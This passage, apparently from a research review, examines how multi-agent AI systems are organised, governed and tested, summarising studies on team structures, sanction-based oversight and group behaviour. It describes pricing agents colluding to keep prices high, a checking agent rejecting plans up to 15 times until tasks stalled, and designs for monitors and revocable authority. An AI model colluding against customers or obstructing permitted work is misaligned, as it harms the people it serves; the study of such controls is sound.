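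| Matrix | A photograph agent works for both a refund manager and a fraud manager | Shares a scarce skill | The managers' demands may conflict |

According to Horling and Lesser, researchers generally agree that no single structure suits every situation. Choosing a structure also gets harder as the group grows. N agents can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 80 agents could have 3,160 links. A strict hierarchy keeps only 79 of these, or 2.5%, because every agent except the one at the top has exactly one link upward.

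Those 79 links can still form very different hierarchies. If all 79 subagents report to one orchestrator, it has 79 reports to read. If it instead appoints 8 managers and divides the other 71 agents among them as evenly as possible, no agent has more than 10 links. But a message between workers under different managers then crosses four links instead of two, and a manager may leave out part of it. Horling and Lesser report this trade-off in a sensor network, where shorter hierarchies gave more accurate results and taller ones put less load on each agent.

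Testing each agent alone would give the same result in all of these arrangements, so the structure plausibly needs its own tests. But counting links cannot show how much the choice of structure matters, because many of the 3,160 pairs of agents may have no useful information to exchange.

### Roles and sanctions for agents

Early researchers mostly wanted systems that worked faster or coped better with change. Recent versions of the argument focus more on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) observe in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that an agent can now copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and combine their results. They compare a common way of training models, in which people rate the answers, to a parent correcting a child. They argue that such one-to-one correction cannot scale to billions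 of agents.

As an alternative, Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment", which relies on lasting roles and norms. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, regardless of who fills them. They want digital equivalents, with people in some roles and AI systems checking one another. For example, a labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

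The claim about scale needs qualifying, because developers train a model rather than each agent separately, so a million copies need no more training than one. That training may not prepare the copies for the effects of being connected and given different instructions, tools and information. The courtroom example also has a weakness, since a clear definition of the judge's role is little help when the judge takes bribes. The essay by Evans and colleagues contains no new experiment, so it is better read as a research proposal than as evidence that institutions can replace careful training.

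In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) offer a more definite design. Their governance graph lists the statuses an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. A separate document, the manifest, states whom each rule covers, what it forbids, when it applies and what the penalty is. Software called the oracle compares records of actions and messages with the manifest, and a controller imposes the penalties. The graph does not change during a run.

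Suppose a subagent pays for a broken lamp without asking for a photograph. The oracle finds the payment in the log, and the controller moves the subagent from active to warned, which brings closer monitoring. Further violations lead to a fine and then to suspension, which takes away its payment tool. The subagent can return to active by following the rules for a set period or completing some other rehabilitation. A graph with only two states, active and suspended, would be easier to check but would treat a $3 overpayment like a $200 one.

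The penalties come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules will lead self-interested participants to a desired result. If a pattern of actions a gives agent i a payoff of uᵢ(a), a sanction Sᵢ(a) changes the payoff to

uᵢᴵ(a) = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a).

An agent has no incentive to break a rule if the expected sanction (the sanction multiplied by the chance of being caught) exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking it. Suppose skipping a photograph raises a subagent's score by 2 points. If the oracle catches every case, a sanction of 3 points is enough to remove the incentive. If it catches one case in four, the sanction has to be more than 8 points.

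A fine works only if the agent's behaviour responds to its score. Suspension doesn't depend on this, because the harness can withhold the payment tool whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Pierucci and colleagues accept that AI systems may lack the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that help human institutions work, and they take this as a reason to rely entirely on formal sanctions. It could equally be a reason to expect less from institutions modelled on human ones, because human institutions have rarely relied on formal sanctions alone.

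Pierucci and colleagues also argue that an institution is easier to verify than its members. Examining each agent and each pair in a group of 80 takes 3,240 checks, and the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the group's size. The graph needs checking only once, and monitoring afterwards grows in proportion to the number of agents.

This comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the figures. If the 80 agents are copies of three designs, there are only six kinds of pair to test. But agents may behave in groups of three in ways they never do in pairs, and 80 agents can form 82,160 such groups. The graph may also need rechecking when new kinds of agent join, because the right size for a sanction depends on what an agent could gain by breaking a rule. Pierucci and colleagues concede that their approach moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions,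 and that there are very many possible graphs.

### What may change and what must stay fixed

Rules and penalties do not settle how much agents may reorganise themselves. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes that the software may change a team's members, the links between them, and their tools, documents and authority for each task. The records, the rules on who may write to them, the separation of roles and a person's power to stop everything would stay fixed.

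Agents receive authority as a lease. The lease specifies the agent and its task, what the agent may read and use, which decisions it may make, its budget and an expiry time. An agent that creates other agents can give them only part of its own authority, and they cannot expand it. Before any action changes the organisation's records or work, software outside the model confirms that the request has the right form, that the lease is active and covers the action, and that any preconditions hold.

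Zhu divides agents into three groups. Operators do the work and can write only to a temporary workspace. Reviewers can approve, reject or reverse work, but they see a case only when the software opens it for them. Supervisors can inspect almost everything and halt a task, but cannot approve work or alter what they inspect. Decisions that are hard to reverse need a second approval, from another reviewer, a fixed software check or a person. The scheme resembles Fama and Jensen's separation of decision management from decision control, although Zhu is more concerned with agents validating their own mistakes than with self-interest.

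Under these rules, the orchestrator in version D could ask for 30 subagents instead of 20, or sort the complaints by product instead of date. It could not make a subagent the reviewer of its own payments, edit the payment log or extend its own lease.

The reduced shares can still add up to more than the parent's budget, as with version D's refund limits. Zhu also proposes budget ceilings for each group and for the whole organisation, which would prevent this if they covered refunds as well as the cost of running the agents.

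Under Zhu's design, revoking every lease should stop the agents from making further consequential changes. This holds only if every such change has to pass the software check, so one shared password could defeat it. Zhu has built a prototype and tried it on small samples, which shows that the design can run but not that it works better than a simpler one. Zhu expects the separation of roles to catch more errors where the stakes are high, but warns that its overhead may outweigh its benefits on routine work. For many tasks, a single strong agent may remain the best choice.

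### When a subagent is only a function call

A programmer might find this argument overblown, since a program can call a function, get a result and carry on without any organisational design. Lee and colleagues provide some support for this view. They describe a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, and argue that because none of the three has objectives of its own, the whole system is still the smallest unit that acts independently.

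Lee and colleagues, however, are asking what makes a society, and a group can need organising without being a society. Malone's definition requires an organisation to have goals but does not require its members to have them. Horling and Lesser chose to include patterns of interaction that exist for only a single task, or even a single moment, in their definition of an organisation. They granted that this is partly a question of terminology, but reasoned that much of a structure's purpose and many of its qualities stay the same however briefly it exists.

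Most of the argument also holds if we call a subagent a function. Software engineers test each function and then the whole program, because parts that work separately can fail together. They would agree that testing one agent is not enough, and would disagree mainly about whether to look to software architecture or management for guidance.

For some subagents, software engineering is a better guide than organisational design. For example, a subagent that receives a photograph and returns "broken" or "not broken" raises no interesting question of authority. But when a subagent chooses its own steps, pays customers and creates helpers, somebody has to settle what it may spend and who can overrule it.

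### Workers without careers

Management theory covers pay, promotion, status and morale at length, but agents have no careers, so none of this applies to them. Zhu therefore examines each practice separately. A designer should first identify the problem that the practice solves in human organisations, and keep it only if agents have the same problem. Ranks that exist to confer status can be dropped. Managers who condense information for a busy executive may still have a counterpart, because an orchestrator's context window is also limited. Where the evidence is unclear, Zhu treats the practice as a hypothesis to test.

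Some differences make agents easier to organise than people. A firm can copy an agent that works well, which it can't do with its best clerk. It can also restart a confused agent without its earlier context. Zhu recommends restarting an agent that has gone wrong from its last accepted record, with evidence of the error, instead of asking it to reconsider in the same context. A retailer could also test two different structures on the same 400 complaints, using fresh copies of the agents so that they don't remember the complaints from the first test, as clerks would. Designers of agent groups can therefore rely on controlled experiments far more than managers can.

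However, copies tend to share mistakes, and rolling back and replaying have limits. In Zhu's design, replaying the log rebuilds the record of what happened and how far each task had got, but it can't recreate deleted files or recover money from a customer's bank. Replaying a log also differs from running the agents again, because a language model may choose differently the second time.

The comparison with firms is therefore most useful for problems of limited information and divided work, and least useful for problems of motivation. Malone similarly wrote in 1986 that some parts of a theory of coordination would apply to both people and computers, and others to only one.

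### Whether well-aligned members are enough

Pierucci and colleagues argue that the structure matters even when every agent reliably does what its principal wants, because agents can each serve their principals well and still produce a bad result together. For instance, two shops might use agents to set prices, and each agent might learn that its owner earns more when both keep prices high. Customers then pay more, although neither agent has disobeyed anyone. A companion paper tests the governance graph on simulated markets with this kind of collusion.

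That reply doesn't cover version D, where all 21 agents work for the same retailer. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972 and Malone summarises, fits this case better. A team's members all value the same results, but each has only some of the information and controls only some of the actions. The team therefore needs an arrangement for who tells whom what and how each member acts on what it knows. Without one, version D's subagents could overspend even if they all had the goal of saving money.

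A capable orchestrator might foresee this and set up a shared counter before creating any subagents. Good members would then produce a good organisation, because they would know how to design one. Testing the orchestrator on single complaints would not show whether it had that skill, so a tester would have to give it jobs large enough to need many subagents and then examine the structures it built. Better orchestrators may therefore take over much of the design work from people, but the results will still need testing.

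### Where the argument holds

How much the organisation of the agents matters depends on how closely their tasks are connected. If 400 complaints share only a budget, testing one subagent on a good sample predicts most of the group's results, and a spending cap deals with most of the rest. But if news of a dropped pallet should change how every subagent treats its lamp complaints, the result depends on whether the news reaches all of them. Zhu's software would choose the structure based on these connections, usually a single chain of work where each step depends on the previous one and parallel workers where the parts are separate.

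Sanctions and reputations also depend on a lasting agent or a lasting record. Warning a subagent that the software deletes after 20 complaints does little unless a record of the warning affects the next agent in the same role. In OpenSage, for instance, a mistaken note in the shared memory can outlast the copy that wrote it. When agents are short-lived but their records last, rules about who may write to the records are likely to matter more than penalties for the agents. The case for testing a group's structure also holds for temporary groups, because they can still divide their work badly.

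Organisational design matters most when subagents hold authority. If subagents only recommend refunds and a clerk decides, a poor structure produces poor advice that the clerk can reject. If each subagent can pay up to $200 per complaint, the orchestrator is distributing the retailer's spending power along with the work. The formal rules may not show which arrangement operates in practice, because a clerk who approves every recommendation leaves the subagents with what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

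Testing one agent in the ordinary way may be nearly enough for 20 research agents that answer unrelated questions, can't change any records and stop running after they report. It is much less adequate for 20 refund agents that share a memory, handle related complaints and can each pay customers without asking permission.

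## Experiments comparing ways to organise agents

Researchers have published several controlled tests since late 2025 that keep the model and tasks the same and change only how the agents work together. On one set of tasks, a team succeeded almost twice as often as a single agent, and on another, less than a third as often. The studies reach different conclusions about which structure is best and whether a team is worth using.

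### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four topologies they had defined (centralised, decentralised, hybrid and independent). The teams typically had three working agents, and those in the decentralised topology debated as equals. The researchers tested all five structures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations. Every structure had the same tools and task prompts.

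| Benchmark | Typical task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a central orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse a company's earnings | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across several websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Manage emails, calendars and customer records | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a fault in real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
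| Terminal-Bench | Administer a computer with typed commands | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Craft an item in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Debating agents did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and WorkBench (+5.6%). Using a team changed scores by an average of −0.3% across all six benchmarks and four kinds of team.

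The run records suggest why the results differ so much. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the only necessary step. On the financial questions, one agent in a team could read the regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these jobs in turn and did each less thoroughly.

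By this reasoning, a team of agents should suit 400 unrelated complaints, but not one disputed order where every step depends on the last. On WorkBench, the benchmark most like refund work because its agents change business records, most ways of organising the agents made little difference.

The teams may have used more computing than the single agent. Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but their efficiency figures don't fit this. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the centralised team must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, its losses in Minecraft look even worse, and part of its gain on the financial questions could come from the extra computing.

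Some samples are also small. Finance Agent has 50 questions, and the two benchmarks on software repair and typed commands used 20 tasks each, so any single result on those two benchmarks is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Errors and the work they cause

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and a centralised team by a factor of 4.4. The first figure can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed 53% of tasks.

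The factor for wrong answers is a simple ratio,

A_task = E_team / E_single,

where E is the share of tasks failed. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for a centralised team.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from a different measure, which uses the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work the agents did because coordination had failed. Each figure is a single value for one structure, used for all six benchmarks. In the statistical analysis, this measure had no clear effect on success by itself once the other features of the team were included.

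The types of mistake are better evidence that a central checker helps. The rate at which a single agent left out facts it had already established was between 15.8% and 25.2%, and the orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. Contradictions also fell, from at least 12.3% to 9.1%. Independent agents made both mistakes about as often as a single agent. But the centralised team solved no more tasks on average than one agent, so it lost elsewhere whatever it gained by catching mistakes.

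The analysis builds on a list of 14 ways that multi-agent systems fail, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts them into faulty specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. In version D, an orchestrator leaving the rule about photographs out of its briefs would be faulty specification. Two subagents settling the same complaint would be misalignment, and failing to notice that the total had passed $10,000 would be poor verification.

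Cemri and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 means that people labelling the same cases agree no more than by chance and 1 means that they always agree, so the categories are clear enough to use consistently. However, the categories are not evidence that a different structure would have prevented the failures, because a single agent can also misread its instructions or skip a check.

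### When a checker won't approve

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) modelled structures for agents on seven historical governments. In the Tang dynasty version, a gatekeeper can return a plan for revision, and six agents carry out the approved plan in parallel. The United States version has five gates, and a rejection ends the task. The Edo-period Japan version has four autonomous agents working in parallel, and the Mongol Empire version is a chain in which each agent passes its work to the next.

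They tested each government and a single agent on 23 PinchBench tasks, including drafting emails and managing calendars. The table gives average percentage scores for five of the eight structures.

| Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
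| Edo Japan | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |

The Tang structure performed best with MiniMax's model and worst with Google's. With Kimi, the gatekeeper rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps without getting approval. A retailer that adds a checking agent to its refund system should therefore limit how many times the agent can send back a proposed refund, and have a clerk decide any that reach the limit.

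Fei and colleagues describe a gap of more than 57 points between the best and worst institution within one model. For MiniMax, the worst case is the single agent, and the gap between the best and worst of the seven governments is 45 points. The governments also differed in their role descriptions and number of agents, not only in their structure. Each combination ran through the tasks once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

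The amount of computing power also varied. With MiniMax, the single agent used about 9,000 tokens per task and the Tang structure used 92,000, so some of the difference in scores may come from the extra computing power. That can't explain the result with Gemini, where the Edo structure used fewer tokens than the single agent and scored 24 points higher.

On ClaweBench, a harder set of 104 tasks, the gap between best and worst shrank to 8–12 points. A plain chain of agents came first with all three models, beating the single agent by 5–8 points. Fei and colleagues conclude that task difficulty can matter more than structure.

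### Working in turn or all at once

Structure also determines what each agent knows before it starts. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared rules for dividing a job in groups of 4 to 256 agents. It reports more than 25,000 runs, although its three series of experiments add up to 20,810. The clearest comparison comes from a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini.

| Rule | What an agent knows when it takes a role | Score |
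|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | The role that one agent has assigned to it | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Under the sequential rule, the experimenter fixes the order, and each agent in turn chooses its own role or decides not to take part. The sequential rule scored 44% higher than the shared rule, in which all the agents choose at once. In a separate test with 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 14% higher than a central coordinator (0.875 against 0.767). With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the advantage was about 12%.

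Dochkina attributes the gain to the information agents have when they choose a role. An agent that can read the finished work fills the gaps in it, while agents that choose at the same time often pick the same role. The disadvantage is that agents have to wait, since the last of 20 cannot start until the other 19 have finished.

These results come from synthetic business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, which are quite unlike handling refunds. The paper describes no tools and no environment for the agents to act on, so they only produced text. They were closer to 16 chat assistants commenting in turn than to agents in the sense used here. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. No person checked a sample of the scores, and Dochkina warns that such judges may prefer longer answers.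 A refund system can also fail in ways that a written plan cannot, for instance by paying the same customer twice.

Dochkina also found that letting agents choose their own roles helped some models and hurt others. In a test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with chosen roles than with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. The other results make this less certain, because GLM-5 did gain from the sequential rule, and the 44% advantage came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. A weaker model may do well choosing its own role if it can see what the other agents have done.

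On the simplest tasks, groups of 64 and 256 agents scored almost the same (0.964 and 0.967), and about 45% of the agents in the larger groups chose not to take part. Both scores were close to the maximum of 1, so there was little room for improvement.

### Searching separately, then checking together

Seeing each other's work is a disadvantage for agents when a problem needs an unusual idea. In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (2026), Lattimer, Chong and colleagues observe that agents working together on a proof tend to settle too early on the same line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin. This resembles groupthink in human committees. The researchers used management research to design a theorem-proving system that first explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer.

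One experiment compared three ways of organising agents, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and the phased organisation solved 18 (78%). The difference between 8 and 18 is hard to attribute to chance, but the five-problem difference between the team and the phased organisation is weaker evidence.

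All three systems used the same model on the same problems, so a better model cannot explain the gain, but more computing could explain some of it. A system that explores many alternatives and checks each one makes more attempts than one that stops at its first idea, and extra attempts would raise the solve rate under almost any organisation. The rise from 35% to 78% measures the effect of organisation alone only if the three systems had similar computing budgets.

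In a separate comparison, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as several teams in a setting called ProgramLab. The better arrangement depended on the task, and the choice made a difference of up to 13 percentage points. Management researchers use the term contingency theory for the idea that the best structure for an organisation depends on its circumstances. Because the agents stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of structure better than the one on mathematics, though the effect is also much smaller.

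Agents can also do original mathematics without a coordinator. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, describes agents from different model families that chose their own research directions and built a shared scientific literature. They obtained new results on five problems, including a better lower bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős. This shows that such a group can succeed, but the study did not include a group with a coordinator for comparison.

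### Stronger models and the 45% mark

Kim and colleagues found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a set of tasks. On the software repair benchmark, using a centralised team raised the number of tasks solved from 1 to 7 out of 20 for GPT-5 nano, but lowered it from 14 to 10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Their explanation is that a capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

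It is plausible that adding agents helps less as the single agent's score rises, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with one term for the single agent's score and another for how that score changes the value of adding agents. When they recalculated the results to allow for having only six benchmarks, the first term remained statistically significant (p = 0.004, meaning that a result this strong would be very unlikely if there were no effect), but the second did not (p = 0.105). The positive effect of the single agent's score may only mean that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

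Luck can also produce part of the pattern. With 20 tasks, a single agent that scores well by chance makes its team look worse by comparison, and one that scores badly by chance makes its team look better.

Other results partly fit the 45% limit. Independent agents solved 35% of the hard mathematics problems, which left plenty of room for better organisation to help. But in the tests with historical governments, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.8% alone, well above the supposed limit, and 87.7% with the Edo structure. The 45% mark is more useful as a reason to test a single agent first than as a rule for when to stop adding agents.

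If it does hold, it applies to a particular combination of model and task. The models in the original comparison date from 2025, and newer ones solve many of the same tasks alone. There would still be a case for using teams, but on harder tasks.

### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues used the same equation to predict how well each combination of model, task and structure would perform. It has 20 parameters, covering the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents exchange. To test the equation, they divided the 260 combinations into five parts and predicted the results for each part after fitting the equation to the other four.

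The quality of such predictions is usually expressed as

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the actual success rate of combination i, ŷᵢ is the predicted rate, and ȳ is the average rate. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average every time. The equation reached 0.373, so its squared errors were about 37% smaller than those of a person who always guessed the average. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

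A much simpler equation using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little to the predictions.

The 87% measures only how often the equation picked the best of the five structures for combinations of model and task held back from the fitting. Random choice would be right 20% of the time. The equation can pick the best structure even when it predicts success rates badly, because the choice depends only on which structure has the highest predicted rate. For example, if it predicts 50% for a team and 40% for a single agent when the true rates are 30% and 20%, it correctly picks the team even though both predictions are 20 percentage points too high.

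The held-back cases came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the 87% doesn't measure how well the equation would choose a team for a retailer's refunds. Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. On the web research benchmark, it picked the hybrid team for all three, but a centralised or debating team did better each time, and the hybrid scored 12 to 17 points below the equation's prediction. A small trial on the retailer's own complaints would be a safer guide than the equation.

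### One agent with skills

Some developers now advise against teams in many cases. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published on 22 October, is about when to fold subagents into the main agent's loop. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), it recommends a single agent that finds its tools through search and loads "skills" (packages of instructions and knowledge for one kind of work) when it needs them. In Anthropic's customer projects, this design was often better than one enormous prompt or a team of subagents, and usually cheaper and faster.

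Many companies had built agent systems that copied their own organisation charts, with one subagent for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns, each from a different department. KIberblick lists the problems that followed. Details disappeared at every handover. Departments built overlapping subagents with no clear owner, or added rules to a shared prompt until the rules contradicted each other. Each department tested its own subagent, but nobody measured the overall result.

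A retailer following this advice would replace its lamp, rug and fraud subagents with one refund agent. That agent would load the lamp rules only when handling a lamp complaint, which keeps its context small without handing the case to another agent. It would also recognise repeat complaints about the same broken lamp, as long as the earlier ones were still in its context or records.

Anthropic made a similar choice for online shopping. 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the design for a shopping agent that the company released in September. One agent handles the whole conversation because the customer's budget, preferences, basket and order status belong together, and passing them between agents would use tokens, take time and lose context.

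The evidence from customer projects is hard to evaluate. KIberblick mentions one unnamed customer that measured its new system as about twice as fast as its earlier multi-agent one, but a system can get faster without making better decisions. Teams that redesign a system also tend to fix other faults at the same time. One reason to trust the advice is that Anthropic sells both kinds of system and charges for tokens, so it has no obvious commercial reason to recommend the one that uses fewer. The advice is also consistent with Anthropic's earlier guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, which reports that some teams spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better prompts for one agent worked equally well.

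An April 2026 experiment by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford, reported in Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system*, supports the same conclusion. A single agent with the same computing budget as a whole team matched or beat the team and spent less. This is the most direct challenge to studies in which the team used more tokens. If a team's advantage disappears when a single agent can think for as long, the customer was paying for extra thinking that a single agent could do.

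Comparisons at equal budgets still leave out some reasons to use a team, such as speed and the limited size of a context window. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues from a single incident that a subagent is most valuable for the detail it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. Skills partly solve this problem by keeping unused instructions out, but they do less about the results of long searches, which stay in the context of the agent that ran them.

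The advice to use one agent is consistent with the claim that organisation matters, because choosing one agent over three departments' subagents is a decision about how to divide work. Supporters of organisational design also complain that nobody tested the overall result.

### Why the studies disagree about central control

The experimental results seem to conflict on whether to put one agent in charge. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a central orchestrator worked best for financial analysis. In tests with three different models, Dochkina found that having agents work in a fixed order beat using a coordinator. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the central agent does.

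In Dochkina's experiment, the coordinator assigns roles before work starts and the other agents then work in parallel, so it cannot correct a bad plan after seeing the results. The orchestrator in the tests by Kim and colleagues can, because it reads what the subagents send back over as many as five rounds. The gatekeeper in the Tang structure can veto work, and the value of that veto depended on whether a particular model could satisfy the gatekeeper. "Central control" can therefore mean planning the work, combining the results or blocking them, and we can infer little about one of these powers from evidence about another.

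The two studies also tested different alternatives. Kim and colleagues did not test agents working in a fixed order, so none of their results contradicts Dochkina's main finding. Their independent team resembles Dochkina's shared rule in that agents work at the same time without seeing one another's results, and both came last on average. This is the strongest point of agreement between the two studies, although the mathematics results suggest an exception early in a search, when agents that see the same idea may all follow it.

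The tasks explain some of the remaining differences. Financial questions divide into parts that an orchestrator can hand out, while a security plan has to be consistent throughout, which favours agents that can read the earlier work. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference between the average scores of centralised and debating teams across all six benchmarks (46.3% and 47.7%), so their results don't support central control as a general rule.

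A strong orchestrator may also matter less than strong subagents. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that a weaker model directing stronger ones beat the reverse arrangement in all three model families, by 2 to 5 points, which is a small difference on 100 tasks. The result still raises doubts about using cheap subagents to save money, although this worked well for Li and colleagues on command-line tasks.

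### Structures that agents choose for themselves

Few of these experiments test agents that reorganise while they work. Kim and colleagues fixed each structure before the run and left only the division of the task to the orchestrator. The seven governments were also fixed, and agents decided only what to do within their roles. Lattimer and colleagues designed both the phased organisation and the two arrangements of ten agents themselves.

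Dochkina's study comes closest to testing reorganisation, because agents under the sequential rule chose their roles during the task and could drop out. They could not add members, change the order or alter one another's instructions. The results support letting agents choose who does what within a procedure set by somebody else. That is much less freedom than the orchestrator has in version D.

The best comparison for spawning agents is still the OpenSage test, in which the ability to create subagents helped an agent reproduce software flaws. The test doesn't show whether the agent chose a good structure, because nobody compared its choices with those of a competent engineer.

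Researchers have proposed systems that would make such choices throughout a job. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) present building a "manager agent" as a challenge for the field. The agent would break a goal into a network of tasks, assign them to people and agents, and adapt the plan as conditions changed. Fei and colleagues suggest adding a layer that switches between structures during a task, for example when a gatekeeper rejects too many plans, but they leave building it to future work.

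A direct test would give one orchestrator the same 400 complaints twice, with the same token budget each time. In one run it could create and rearrange agents freely, and in the other it would have to use a team an engineer had designed. Both runs would use a copy of the payment system so no real money moved. The tester would count wrong payments, duplicate refunds and the total paid out.

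## Experiments on how groups of agents behave

Experiments that compare group structures mostly measure how much work a group gets done. Others examine how agents behave, such as whether they repeat each other's mistakes, keep useful facts to themselves, fix prices or obstruct one another. Many of these come from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which the company's Frontier Red Team put groups of its Claude models into shared settings. The results help show whether tests of a single agent can predict how a group will behave.

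### Searching software for flaws

The team started 45 agents, gave each its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and the same prompt, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent then judged whether each flaw was valid and new. For comparison, the team assigned independent agents to sections of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

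That ratio of almost 13 to 1 exaggerates the benefit of working together. The group used 27 million tokens and found 9.9 flaws per million, while the independent agents used 6.5 million and found 3.2 per million. The group could also search anywhere, whereas the independent agents had to focus on each project's core directories. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those directories. Without them, the group found roughly 4.9 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this basis. A fair test would give the independent agents the same budget and the same freedom to search.

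Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the independent agents found 9 that the much bigger search had missed. The forum did lead the agents to build tools for themselves and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which a test of one agent would not have shown. But this was an easy setting for a group, because an agent that overlooked a flaw did not spoil the others' work.

### Building a game together

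Agents depend on each other more when they write one program. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy web game. One prompt told the agents to form their own teams, a second named the teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were bad under all three prompts, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

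The choice of model made a large difference. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) but merged few of them into the code, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

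The measure of shared work explains how the team could tell cooperation from avoidance. If an agent wrote a fraction p of a file, other agents wrote 1 − p of it. The agent's score is the average of 1 − p over all its files, weighted by p:

sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p.

An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores about 0.08 (0.09/1.1), while one that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5. A few small edits to other agents' files therefore barely raise the score. The Opus 4.8 agents would have looked like good collaborators if judged only on merged requests.

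The chief executive's failure to help is weak evidence against putting one agent in charge. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critique published three days later, points out that this executive existed only as a role in a prompt. It had a decision right but not the permissions to enforce it, so it could not cancel work, control a budget or refer an unclear question to a person.

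### Copies that choose alike

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Each had to name a branch, which is a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the team asked a group of agents to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have discussed their plans first. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

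A tester could have predicted this by running one agent alone 30 times, which would show that it usually picks the same name. A single run would not reveal the problem, because the name causes no trouble until two agents need it. In an earlier coding project at Anthropic, parallel agents worked well while each had a different failing test to fix. When they all moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

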